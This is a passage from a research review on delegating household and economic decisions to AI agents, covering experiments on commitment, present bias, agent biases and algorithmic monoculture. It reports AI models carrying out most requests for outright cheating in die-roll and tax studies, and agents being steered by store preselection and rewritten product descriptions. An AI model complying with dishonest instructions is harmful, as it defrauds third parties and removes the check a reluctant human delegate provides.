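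The third experiment is the most informative about reflection. De Melo and colleagues added a group who had no agent but stated in advance which offers they would accept. This group accepted 46% of the unfair offers, almost the same as the people who programmed agents. So the agent's only contribution was an occasion to decide ahead of time. This is good evidence that deciding ahead matters, but it does little to support using agents, since a person could get the same benefit by writing down their decisions in advance.

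In the negotiation, participants sold mobile phones to a buyer who followed a script and conceded very little. People who had taught an agent how to respond made a final demand averaging 484 points out of a possible 760, compared with 307 for those who bargained directly. The people using agents also reached a deal about half as often, and participants who reached no deal received no lottery tickets. De Melo and colleagues interpret the higher demands as a stronger concern for fairness. The results could equally show people losing out by committing in advance to a position they could have changed if they had bargained directly.

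De Melo and colleagues think that people who plan for every possibility deliberate more and take a broader view. This is plausible, but they inferred it from people's choices and did not measure how much anyone thought. In the first experiment, the "programming" consisted only of entering an offer. Other studies they review found that people instructed agents to bargain more selfishly than they would themselves.

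The same three researchers ran a larger study on self-driving cars, *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019). The Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019) reports that the study had 1,225 volunteers and that Gratch had expected acting through a machine to make people more selfish. Participants chose between running the air conditioning for their own comfort and leaving it off to help the environment. They cooperated more when they programmed the car than when they decided as they went along, apparently because they thought less about the immediate reward. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* adds that this held even when people could change the program later.

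However, people may not be firmly committed to a policy they state in advance. Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2018) found that people differ widely in which negotiating tactics they would approve for a representative, and that dealing with an artificial agent can change those views, often dramatically.

### Holding to a plan in a group

Advance instructions might matter more when people have to rely on one another. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) put participants in groups of six and gave each 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reached 120 units, half of the group's starting money, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose all their remaining money.

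In one version of the game, participants chose among five ready-made agents, identified only by letters. One always gave 2 units, for example, and another gave only if the others had given enough. In a second version, participants set up their own agent, choosing its opening contribution and how it would respond to the rest of the group. Nobody could change agents once the game had started.

Groups that played for themselves reached the target 66.7% of the time, compared with 87% for groups using ready-made agents and 87.5% for groups that set up their own. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the agents worked as commitment devices. Players who decide round by round are tempted to let others pay, and they hold back when they feel betrayed, whereas an agent sticks to the plan. When three humans played alongside three agents, the groups succeeded only 68.8% of the time, so the benefit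 did not extend to people who were still deciding each round.

These percentages come from 12, 15 and 8 groups. Two more successes among the human groups would have raised their success rate to 83% and removed most of the difference. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that COVID-19 prevented further sessions and that most participants were students.

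A larger follow-up makes the result look less robust. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) studied 460 people in 115 groups of four, with a 50% risk of loss instead of 90%. When players could give 0, 2 or 4 units, delegating groups contributed more but were no more likely to succeed. When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with about half of those that delegated. Delegating groups aimed for roughly the right total, but some gave too much and others too little because nobody could adjust along the way.

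Terrucha and colleagues then had everyone play an unannounced second game, and let the delegators revise their agents first. Delegators whose group had failed contributed considerably more in the second game. Groups of people who had played for themselves and failed tended to contribute even less, although there were only seven such groups. Overall, delegators were also more likely than people who played for themselves to change how they played.

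Among the findings in favor of delegation, this one comes closest to showing reflective correction. People saw a bad result and changed their policy, perhaps more calmly than players who had just watched others hold back. They could no longer correct small errors during a game, but they were at least as willing to revise their plan between games. However, the experimenters gave them the opportunity by stopping play and asking for new instructions, and a household agent might run for years without a similar interruption.

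### Instructions that let people look away

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) presents the most serious evidence against the hopeful view. The researchers asked 597 people to report ten die rolls and paid them a cent per point reported. The actual rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reports to a simple program, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

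| How people gave instructions | What they had to specify | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Each report, after seeing the roll | about 95% |
| Rules | What to report for each face of the die | about 75% |
| Examples | Which of three sets of past reports the program should learn from | about 50% |
| Goal | A setting on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

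In a second study of 801 people, delegation was optional, and those who delegated showed nearly the same pattern. About half of the participants delegated whichever method they were given, although Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. Participants therefore do not seem to have sought out an excuse to cheat, but many used one when they had it.

The explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone writing rules has to tell the program to report a 1 as a 6, whereas someone turning a dial toward profit can leave the program to work out how, without stating the lie. The dial probably exaggerates the difference, because only its most extreme setting counted as honest and a person could choose a setting slightly below it without much thought. Still, the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead.

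The result for rules is harder to reconcile with the findings of de Melo and colleagues. Participants who set rules had to state a policy explicitly, as de Melo's participants did when programming agents, yet they cheated more than people who reported each roll themselves. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this. One possible reason is that cheating by hand on ten rolls takes up to ten separate lies, while a rule takes one. Deciding in advance spares people temptation, but also the discomfort they would have felt in the moment, so it can hold them to a bad plan as effectively as a good one. The games also differed, since an unfair offer hurts another player, while a false die roll costs only the researchers.

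Researchers on both sides treat the matter as unsettled. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. Its coauthors include Tom Lenaerts, who worked on the collective-risk games, and Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the die rolls.

People mostly instruct today's agents in ordinary language, which can be as exact as a rule or as vague as a dial setting. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write such instructions, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, similar to the share when people set rules. Outside raters judged that 40% had asked for it. People asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human in the die game, and for only slightly more in a version about declaring income for tax.

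The human delegates, however, carried out only roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for outright cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60% to 95%. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The difference still matters for reflection, because a human assistant who balks at an instruction gives the person who wrote it a reason to reconsider, which is lost when an agent complies without comment.

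In both the die-roll and the tax studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Most people in the earlier collective-risk experiment also preferred to play for themselves. Most of these participants wanted to keep even a tedious task with a few cents at stake, though Sunstein is right that some people choose not to choose.

Even when both the agent and the errands are honest, the difference between giving rules and giving goals still matters. "Spend less on food" leaves the agent to decide between cheaper brands and fewer fresh vegetables, and the household may never notice that there was a decision to make. "Buy store brands, except for coffee" requires a person to make that decision, but it takes more thought to write. The two main arguments for delegation therefore conflict, because the instructions that save the most attention prompt the least reflection.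 The conflict is smallest when a decision recurs often and circumstances stay the same, because one careful instruction can then cover a year of orders. It returns whenever circumstances change and someone has to remember that the instruction exists.

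## The view that agents and people reason by different standards

When someone tells an agent to "spend less on food", it has to infer what they want, and the most readily available evidence is what they bought before. Some researchers see a mismatch between agents and people that better instructions would only partly fix. An agent pursues a stated or inferred objective, while the person using it has several conflicting objectives, changes them over time and sometimes learns only afterwards that a choice was a mistake. An agent that follows someone's past choices can therefore keep repeating the ones they regret.

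### Coherent or reasonable

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) point out in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that computer scientists don't agree on what makes an agent rational. A common textbook definition is that a rational agent acts to achieve the best outcome, or the best expected outcome when results are uncertain. This is unrealistic for every action in most environments, so researchers have proposed weaker standards. A "calculatively rational" agent would find the best action eventually, though perhaps too late to use it. A "boundedly optimal" agent does at least as well as any other agent with the same computing power. Simon's bounded rationality has had surprisingly little influence on AI. All of these standards judge how well an agent pursues an objective that somebody has already set.

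Economists have usually defined rationality as consistency among a person's preferences. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought this was the wrong standard for people, and *Kahneman's tryst with reasonableness* (Banerjee and Dold, 2024) sets out his objections. He called it "too demanding", because no finite mind can keep all its preferences consistent, and also "far too permissive", because any choice that fits a person's other preferences counts as rational. By this standard, an addict who consistently prefers to take drugs is rational, even if they later regret it. Kahneman preferred to ask whether a choice was reasonable, judged from the point of view of the person looking back: "It's not reasonable to do something that you will regret later."

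This standard fits reflective correction well, because such correction often starts with regret. But Kahneman never fully developed the idea, and he warned against putting too much weight on regret, which hindsight can distort. Someone who buys travel insurance and has an uneventful trip may regret a sensible purchase. Kahneman also didn't equate being reasonable with slow thinking, which can also lead to errors.

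In *Interview with Ralph Hertwig on Biases* (2016), Hertwig argues that coherence still matters when it serves a goal such as fairness or predictability, although he sees little evidence that incoherent choices do people much harm. Predictability is a large part of what people want from a shopping agent, so it may be right for the agent to be more consistent than its user.

People also form their preferences partly by choosing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. These can conflict, and acting on a preference can change it. In many experiments, people who chose between two items tended to rate the chosen one higher afterwards and the rejected one lower. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes a taste test in which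 experimenters secretly swapped the jams participants had picked, and the participants then justified choices they had not made. People apparently infer what they like partly from what they think they chose. If so, someone who lets an agent choose for them loses some of the evidence about their own tastes, and may treat the agent's choices as evidence instead.

The rating experiments are weaker evidence than they look. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) describes a serious flaw that Chen and Risen had identified. A first rating measures a preference imperfectly, and the choice reveals more about what the person liked all along, so the later ratings could move apart even if no preference had changed. Kanwal and Tran cite later work that still finds an effect, mostly when people's initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Much household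 shopping involves preferences of this kind.

### A takeaway on Friday night

Present bias is the tendency to overvalue immediate outcomes compared with later ones. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) represents it with a factor, β, which is 1 for someone without the bias and lower for someone with it. In its simplest version, the model multiplies the value of every future outcome by β.

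Suppose a takeaway gives someone 10 units of pleasure now and 14 units of displeasure later, from the money spent, bad sleep and a missed savings target. If their β is 0.6, whether they want the takeaway depends on when they think about it.

| When the person considers it | Pleasure | Later cost | Total | Order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday night, hungry | 10 | 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Several days ahead | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 | −2.4 | No |
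| On reflection, with equal weights | 10 | 14 | −4 | No |

An agent that assumes people choose rationally will see the Friday order and infer that the later cost is below 10. The order shows only that 0.6 times the cost is below 10, so the cost could be anything up to about 16.7. If it is between 10 and 16.7, the person will order the takeaway and regret it, but the agent will count the order as a good choice and reorder the following Friday.

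This removes the moment at which regret might have changed the habit. Someone ordering by hand has to open the app again a week later, perhaps remembering how they felt on Saturday. Small obstacles like this can matter, though the loss is easy to exaggerate because the person in the example gives in on Friday nights anyway. If choosing a restaurant and entering a card number takes 2 units of effort, ordering is worth 10 − 2 − 8.4 = −0.4, and the person cooks instead. An agent that saves them the effort makes the takeaway the preferred choice again. It also never asks them on a Tuesday, when they would have refused, whether they want a standing order.

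### The potato-chip problem

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a company could make the same mistake even if it cared only about its users' happiness. The paper compares such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

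They model a user scrolling through posts or videos, with control shared between an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p, which they call "moreishness", and the user then continues automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Every item also uses up time worth W elsewhere. The user's expected benefit, S, and the expected number of items they consume, T, are:

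S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In both equations, the part containing q covers the time when system 2 still benefits from the session. The part containing p covers the items that system 1 keeps consuming afterwards, which lengthen the session but only use up the user's time. If S would be negative, the user doesn't visit.

With v = 2 and W = 1, the equations give these results:

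| Content | q | p | Items consumed (T) | Benefit to user (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 | 3 |
| Much more moreish | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7 | 1 |

A company that sees sessions grow from four items to five can't tell whether its users are better or worse off. If it keeps making its content more moreish, sessions get longer until p passes 0.8, when the user abruptly quits.

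Kleinberg and colleagues note that a browser plug-in working only for the user would have the same problem, because it would have only the same behavior to learn from. An AI agent that learns from past orders has a similar problem. It may also remove a safeguard, because in the model system 2 decides whether to visit the platform, and an agent that reorders automatically makes that decision for the user.

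In the model, moreish content can also be more valuable, so people needn't distrust something just because they find it hard to resist. A host can safely keep refilling the salad bowl, for example. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without trying to prove it, that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones. Unlike the platform in the model, an agent has the advantage of being able to ask people what they want.

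### Expecting people to be rational

The takeaway example depends on an agent assuming that people choose rationally. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested whether language models, which underlie most current agents, make this assumption. They asked several models to predict the choices people had made between two gambles in 9,831 problems. They compared the predictions with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

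People's choices correlated with this rule at 0.48, but GPT-4o's predictions of those choices correlated with it at 0.94 when the model reasoned step by step. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were less rational and closer to what the humans had done.

In another experiment, the models inferred what someone liked from the set of objects that person had chosen. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those that people drew from the same choices. People also seem to treat one another as more rational than they are. A human assistant who saw a year of Friday takeaways might conclude that the customer was happy with them. A spouse might too, but would also see how the customer felt on Saturday morning.

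These models are from 2024, and without step-by-step reasoning their predictions matched neither people nor the rule very well. Misjudging gambles is also different from misjudging impulses. Some evidence suggests the problem is wider, though. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* (2025) describes a later study in which AI systems overestimated how strategically people think. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) notes that AI assistants do not yet fully capture people's bias toward the present.

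### Telling an agent or showing it

People can give an agent instructions instead of relying on their past choices, which may mislead it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches. In the study, 267 US adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. They later made 13 similar choices themselves. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the person's earlier choices and another copy the person's instructions, then counted how many of the new choices each predicted. The agents' choices could determine the participants' bonuses, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

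| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Their written instructions | 71% |
| Their 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Examples of people's choices worked slightly better than their instructions, and as few as two well-chosen examples did as well as the average set of instructions. Instructions that Claude wrote did nearly as well as the choices themselves, so the difficulty seems to lie in how people describe their preferences. Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long as people's.

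Results varied widely between people. Past choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions for 28%, and the rest did equally well with either. Past choices had their biggest advantage among people whose choices broke the usual rules of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Both probabilities have fallen to a quarter of what they were, so someone following the rules would not switch. People who do switch may have preferences that are harder to put into words.

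Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% picked that agent, which is not reliably different from chance. People who don't know which kind of information represents them better are poorly placed to correct an agent that has misunderstood them.

Ellis and Huang judged the agents by how well they matched what people later chose. That makes sense for lotteries, but suppose someone orders a takeaway every Friday and wants to stop. By the same measure, an agent that kept ordering would get a perfect score if the person's habit continued, and one that followed their written instruction to stop would get zero. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that present bias would make it unclear what a person truly prefers. Their results therefore favor showing an agent a person's choices if the goal is to predict that person, but offer little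 guidance on helping someone who wants to change.

The AI model can also matter. When the researchers gave agents both a person's instructions and their earlier choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Two people with the same takeaway habit and the same resolution to break it might therefore get different dinners if their agents use different models.

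### Agents have biases too

Agents also fall short of the textbook standard, though less than people do on some tests. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) used questionnaires from several fields and found that language models were highly rational overall, especially the larger ones. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites research in which models chose between gambles more consistently than people did but discounted the future more heavily. An agent that is more impatient than its user would be poorly suited to helping that user resist takeaways.

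Features that online shops use to steer human customers also work on agents. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents, running on six AI models, each buy six items from a simulated grocery store. Each item came in two versions. For some agents, the store preselected one version, and for others it labeled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which version they promoted, so an agent that ignored the promotion would pick the promoted version about half the time.

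| Promotion | Promoted version chosen, no reasoning | Promoted version chosen, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 50% | about 50% |
| Already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning made agents somewhat less likely to accept the store's selection, mainly in the larger models. It also made them slightly more likely to follow other customers, mainly in the smaller models. Asking an agent to think harder may therefore reduce one bias and increase another.

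"Bias" may be too strong a word for the satisfaction result. The agents' instructions were to choose their "preferred product", with no mention of budget or taste, and a shopper with no other information could sensibly follow the ratings. The effects might be much smaller for an agent that knew what its user wanted. Accepting whatever the store has already selected is harder to defend, because users who would have seen the ticked box if they had shopped for themselves may never learn that there was another option.

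The way a user describes a purchase also affects what an agent buys. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models on 140,000 choices between standard and premium products. Some requests suggested pleasure, such as a treat after earning a small reward, and others suggested a practical purchase. On average, models were more than twice as likely to pick the premium product when the request suggested pleasure. Without either cue, they leaned toward the premium product. Using larger models or step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect.

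People shift in the same direction because, according to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, thinking of a purchase as a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, so the models seem to make similar choices for different reasons. This could make mistakes harder to correct. Many people have learned not to shop when hungry, but that doesn't help them with an agent that buys expensive jam because someone mentioned having had a good week.

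### What an agent will recommend

Developers use alignment training to adjust a model toward values such as safety and honesty, which can make the model very unlikely to give some recommendations. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) uses the title phrase to mean the range of recommendations that a model can still realistically produce after this training.

Let p₀ be the probabilities with which a model recommends each option when asked a neutral question. Another set of probabilities, p, is feasible if D(p‖p₀) ≤ κ, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and κ is the furthest the model can move from p₀. A user can try different prompts but can't increase κ. If a model recommends the cautious option 90% of the time, κ must be at least 0.51 before any prompt can make it favor the alternative. The threshold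 is 1.61 for a model that starts at 99% and 2.76 for one that starts at 99.9%.

Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food producer is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or halt production and find the source. Park first asked each model a neutral question and then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. He counted how often the pressure changed a model's usual recommendation in cases where it had initially recommended the cautious option.

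| Model | Recommendations that changed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Training also changed how Llama ranked the groups affected by a decision. Between the two versions, the share of rankings with shareholders at the top fell from 69% to 28%, and the share with customers at the top rose from 8% to 42%.

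Some of this rigidity is welcome. Most people would want a model to keep recommending that the company find the contamination, however impatient its shareholders are. Park mostly applied pressure, and a model that resists pressure might still respond to a good reason. The models tested are small, and the Llama comparison does not separate the effects of alignment from those of training to follow instructions.

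People who use an agent in everyday life may get advice that looks tailored to them but isn't. Suppose a person asks whether to leave a secure job, and the agent recommends staying to nearly everyone who asks. The advice may be right for most of them. But someone who has always been too cautious won't learn this about themselves from the agent, and can't tell from its answer how unlikely it was to recommend leaving.

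### Protecting people from their impulses

People can tell an agent their considered aims, so it doesn't have to learn from their impulses. The person in the takeaway example values Friday's order at 1.6 on Friday night but at −2.4 a few days earlier, so if the agent asks on Tuesday, they will tell it not to order. In experiments by De Melo and colleagues, people accepted fewer unfair offers when they decided in advance, which suggests that asking in advance can also work with real people.

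*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* analyzes a formal version of this kind of help. A person with present bias works through a series of tasks toward a goal and may give up when the next step looks too hard. Someone else can help them reach the goal by removing distracting tasks or adding shortcuts. A household agent might do this by hiding takeaway offers and having the ingredients for a ten-minute dinner delivered on Friday afternoon. For many people this would be better than facing the same temptation every week, and it would be based on a decision they had thought about.

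Critics may call this paternalistic. Banerjee and Dold describe a similar dispute in public policy, where some researchers object to using people's biases to steer them toward outcomes such as eating less fatty food, and would rather improve the reasoning that comes before a choice. The objection is strong against an agent that hides takeaways because it has decided that its user will regret them, but weaker when the user asked it to hide them. People often restrict themselves in similar ways, such as by leaving their credit cards at home or not keeping chips in the house.

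Help is harder to separate from paternalism when the user changes their mind. If they ask for a takeaway on Friday and the agent orders it at once, Tuesday's instruction achieved little. If the agent refuses, it is enforcing an old preference against the person who now has to live with the result. One compromise is to make any change to the instruction take effect the next day. Both the pleasure and the drawbacks of the takeaway would then lie in the future, so a user who still thinks takeaways are a bad idea would leave the instruction alone, while one who has really changed their mind would wait only a day.

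Kanwal and Tran accept that some shaping of preferences is legitimate, as when schools encourage fairness or health services help people stop smoking. They want AI systems to influence people only in ways those people would endorse on reflection, and without manipulating them. This test is sensible but hard to apply when the agent has also influenced the reflection. Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that people's choices are not always independent evidence of their welfare if AI has changed their options. The same could be true of the aims people state after months of an agent's suggestions.

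Aims that people have thought through can also be mistaken, as with the household's plan to cook five nights a week. If an agent enforced that plan by refusing to order Friday takeaways, it would hide a sign that the plan was unrealistic. An agent that learned only from the orders would abandon the plan without asking whether anyone still wanted it. An agent that knew about both the plan and the orders could point out the conflict and let the household decide which to change. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the agents with both kinds of information couldn't do this because they had to pick a lottery.

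## The view that society loses a means of correcting mistakes

Managers and officials learn about many of their failures from complaints, refusals, lost customers and votes, all of which begin with someone noticing that something is wrong. For example, someone who finds slimy spinach in the fridge may buy less of it, and may also complain to the shop. The complaint does little for them, since it takes ten minutes and gets a refund of perhaps $3, but it helps other customers more if it leads the manager to discover that a supplier's truck has broken refrigeration.

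Some researchers therefore think delegation could harm society even if it helped every person who delegated. A household deciding whether to use an agent weighs the time it will save against the mistakes the agent might make. It has no reason to consider what the shop would have learned from its complaints. If one household stops complaining, it makes no difference, but if most customers do, the manager may not hear about the truck for months.

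### Complaints, refusals and votes

Some of the best data on lost contact with users come from software. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), Koren, Békés and colleagues studied open-source programs, whose code anyone can use and build on. Their maintainers rely on users to read the documentation, report bugs and ask questions in public. When an AI agent picks and assembles these programs, the person it works for may not know which ones it used.

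Koren and colleagues cite research showing that access to ChatGPT cut activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, by about 25% within six months. The creator of Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for styling web pages, reported in 2026 that traffic to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, although more people were using Tailwind than ever. Revenue had fallen by close to 80%.

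These figures measure contact in general, so a question put to a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow isn't necessarily an unreported bug. But maintainers also earn a living through this contact, from consulting, paid extras and reputation. In Koren and colleagues' model, if direct contact is maintainers' only source of income, wider use of agents reduces the number and quality of free components, and users end up worse off even though agents make them more productive. In the model, this harm disappears if only professional developers use agents and the public still deals with the software directly.

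In other cases, users don't complain because they don't see the problem. *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, warns that a platform's own shopping agent may favor the platform's products. Most users will find the agent helpful and won't realize that it limited their choices from the start.

Whether an order is refused depends on who carries it out. A benefits clerk may balk at denying a claim, and a manager who has to argue with the clerk may reconsider the rule. AI agents may refuse less often, as AI models did in the die-roll experiments. Replacing clerks with agents could therefore remove this check unless developers train the agents to object.

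Voting is less directly connected to the errands people delegate today. Suppose an agent fills in a 40-page benefits form in a few seconds. Its user is much better off but no longer has a reason to ask a politician for a shorter form, so people without agents have fewer allies in asking for one. This is a guess about how voters would behave, and they might just as easily use the time they save to follow politics.

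### What a sale no longer shows

Switching could become a stronger signal, because an agent can compare electricity tariffs every month, which few people bother to do. But a company also needs to know why its customers left or stayed. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) gives the example of two guests whose agents book the same hotel, one because it is quiet and the other because it is near a meeting. The bookings look identical, so they don't help the owner decide whether to pay for soundproofing or transport links.

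More bookings may not help either. Suppose soundproofing would be worth 0.5 to guests who need it and −0.3 to guests who don't, because they would also pay higher prices. If agents for both kinds of guest choose the hotel 80% of the time, the bookings don't show how many guests are of each kind. The average value of soundproofing could then be anything from −0.3 to 0.5, however many bookings the hotel receives.

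Gupta tested this with two small AI models that made 4,800 choices for invented customers. The records of those choices never showed which of two investments was better. When the models instead reported each customer's main priority, three of nine comparisons gave a clear answer. Seven did when a simple program copied the priorities directly. Gupta acknowledges that human choices can be just as ambiguous. The remedy may be fairly simple, since agents could pass on the reason for a purchase.

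Sellers may be able to extract some of this information anyway. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for a buyer described to it in words. From the conversation alone, the seller's side could estimate almost exactly how much the buyer would pay. A seller could use this estimate to charge the buyer more, but other people wouldn't learn anything from it the way they would from a public price.

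Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, distinguish two harms from agents that misjudge what their users want. The user may get the wrong goods. If many agents make such mistakes, prices may also stop reflecting what people want, and producers who follow those prices will make the wrong things. The second harm does not arise if the market is large and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

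Suppose shoppers would pay an average of $4 for a box of tomatoes. If half the agents overestimate this by $1 and half underestimate it by $1, the average stays at $4. If all the agents run on a model that overestimates by $1, the average becomes $5, and farmers will grow more tomatoes than people want. As *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* explains, when everyone buys through an agent, the agents' willingness to pay makes up the whole demand curve, so farmers would see strong demand and no sign of the mistake.

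Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which AI agents' skewed choices distort demand and lower prices enough to leave consumers better off, even after counting the agents' mistakes.

Agents' mistakes probably won't cancel out. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had agents choose from eight products in a mock online shop, with instructions to pick something that would suit a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row of the page to favoring those in the top row, and market shares changed substantially. A watchmaker whose sales fell after such an update might wrongly conclude that customers liked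 its watches less.

Sellers can also get agents to choose a product more often without improving it. Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite product descriptions, and a single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the tests. The models tested are now old, and agents given information about their users' tastes would probably differ more in what they chose.

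Governments could face a similar problem. Economists usually assume that people who choose their own hours stop at about the point where another hour's pay is no longer worth the effort. Working slightly less then leaves them almost as well off, so officials who see incomes dip after a tax rise need not count the dip itself as a loss to workers. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) show in *Welfare-Opaque Income* that this reasoning fails when an AI agent sets the hours by a rule the government cannot see.

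Suppose three drivers have the same income, and each works one hour less after a tax rise.

| Who set the driver's hours | After-tax pay lost | Value of the free hour to the driver | Effect of working less |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver | $15 | $15 | $0 |
| An agent that schedules too much work | $15 | $22 | +$7 |
| An agent that schedules too little work | $15 | $9 | −$6 |

The tax office sees three identical responses, although working less makes one driver better off and another worse off. The problem is smaller if agents serve only the worker. Zhang and colleagues ran 4,500 tests on five AI models, and models told to serve only the worker picked the best option essentially every time. When given a conflicting objective, some models moved toward higher incomes and others toward lower ones, while Claude mostly kept to the best option.

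### A million people and one model

Shared mistakes affect more than prices. Suppose a million people decide whether to renew an insurance policy, and each independently gets it wrong 5% of the time. They then switch to agents that all run on one model. The model gets the decision wrong only 1% of the time, but when it does, it gets it wrong for everyone at once.

| | Separate decisions | One shared model |
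|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given person is wrong | 5% | 1% |
| Expected number of people wrong | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Usual result | Within about 650 of 50,000 | Nobody wrong |
| Chance that all million are wrong at once | Practically zero | 1% |
| Chance of this at least once in 100 rounds | Practically zero | 63% |

Each person is right to prefer the shared model, which cuts their own risk by four fifths. But no round has the average of 10,000 mistakes, because nobody is wrong in 99 rounds out of 100, on average, and everyone is wrong in the other. The 63% figure assumes that a failure in one round doesn't affect the next.

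If harm grows in proportion to the number of mistakes, the shared model is still five times better. It can be worse only if harm grows faster than that. Suppose each scattered mistake costs $10, so the people deciding separately lose an average of $500,000 in total. The shared model does worse once each mistake in a mass failure costs more than $50. That could easily happen if a million households found out after the same flood that their insurance had lapsed, but it is hard to imagine if they had all received the wrong detergent.

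Scattered mistakes are also easier to recognize in one respect. When 950,000 people get a decision right, the others can see from their neighbors' results that they could have done better, a comparison that isn't possible if everyone makes the same choice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno similarly argue that a population needs diverse decisions to solve problems and correct errors.

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the formal theory to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed that a shared system can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgments would. Bommasani and colleagues later measured how often systems with shared components exclude the same people. If ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants,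 independently of one another, almost no good applicant is rejected by all ten. If the employers all use the same model, that share rises to 10%.

Using several models would largely solve this if they made independent mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Spiro concludes that asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one.

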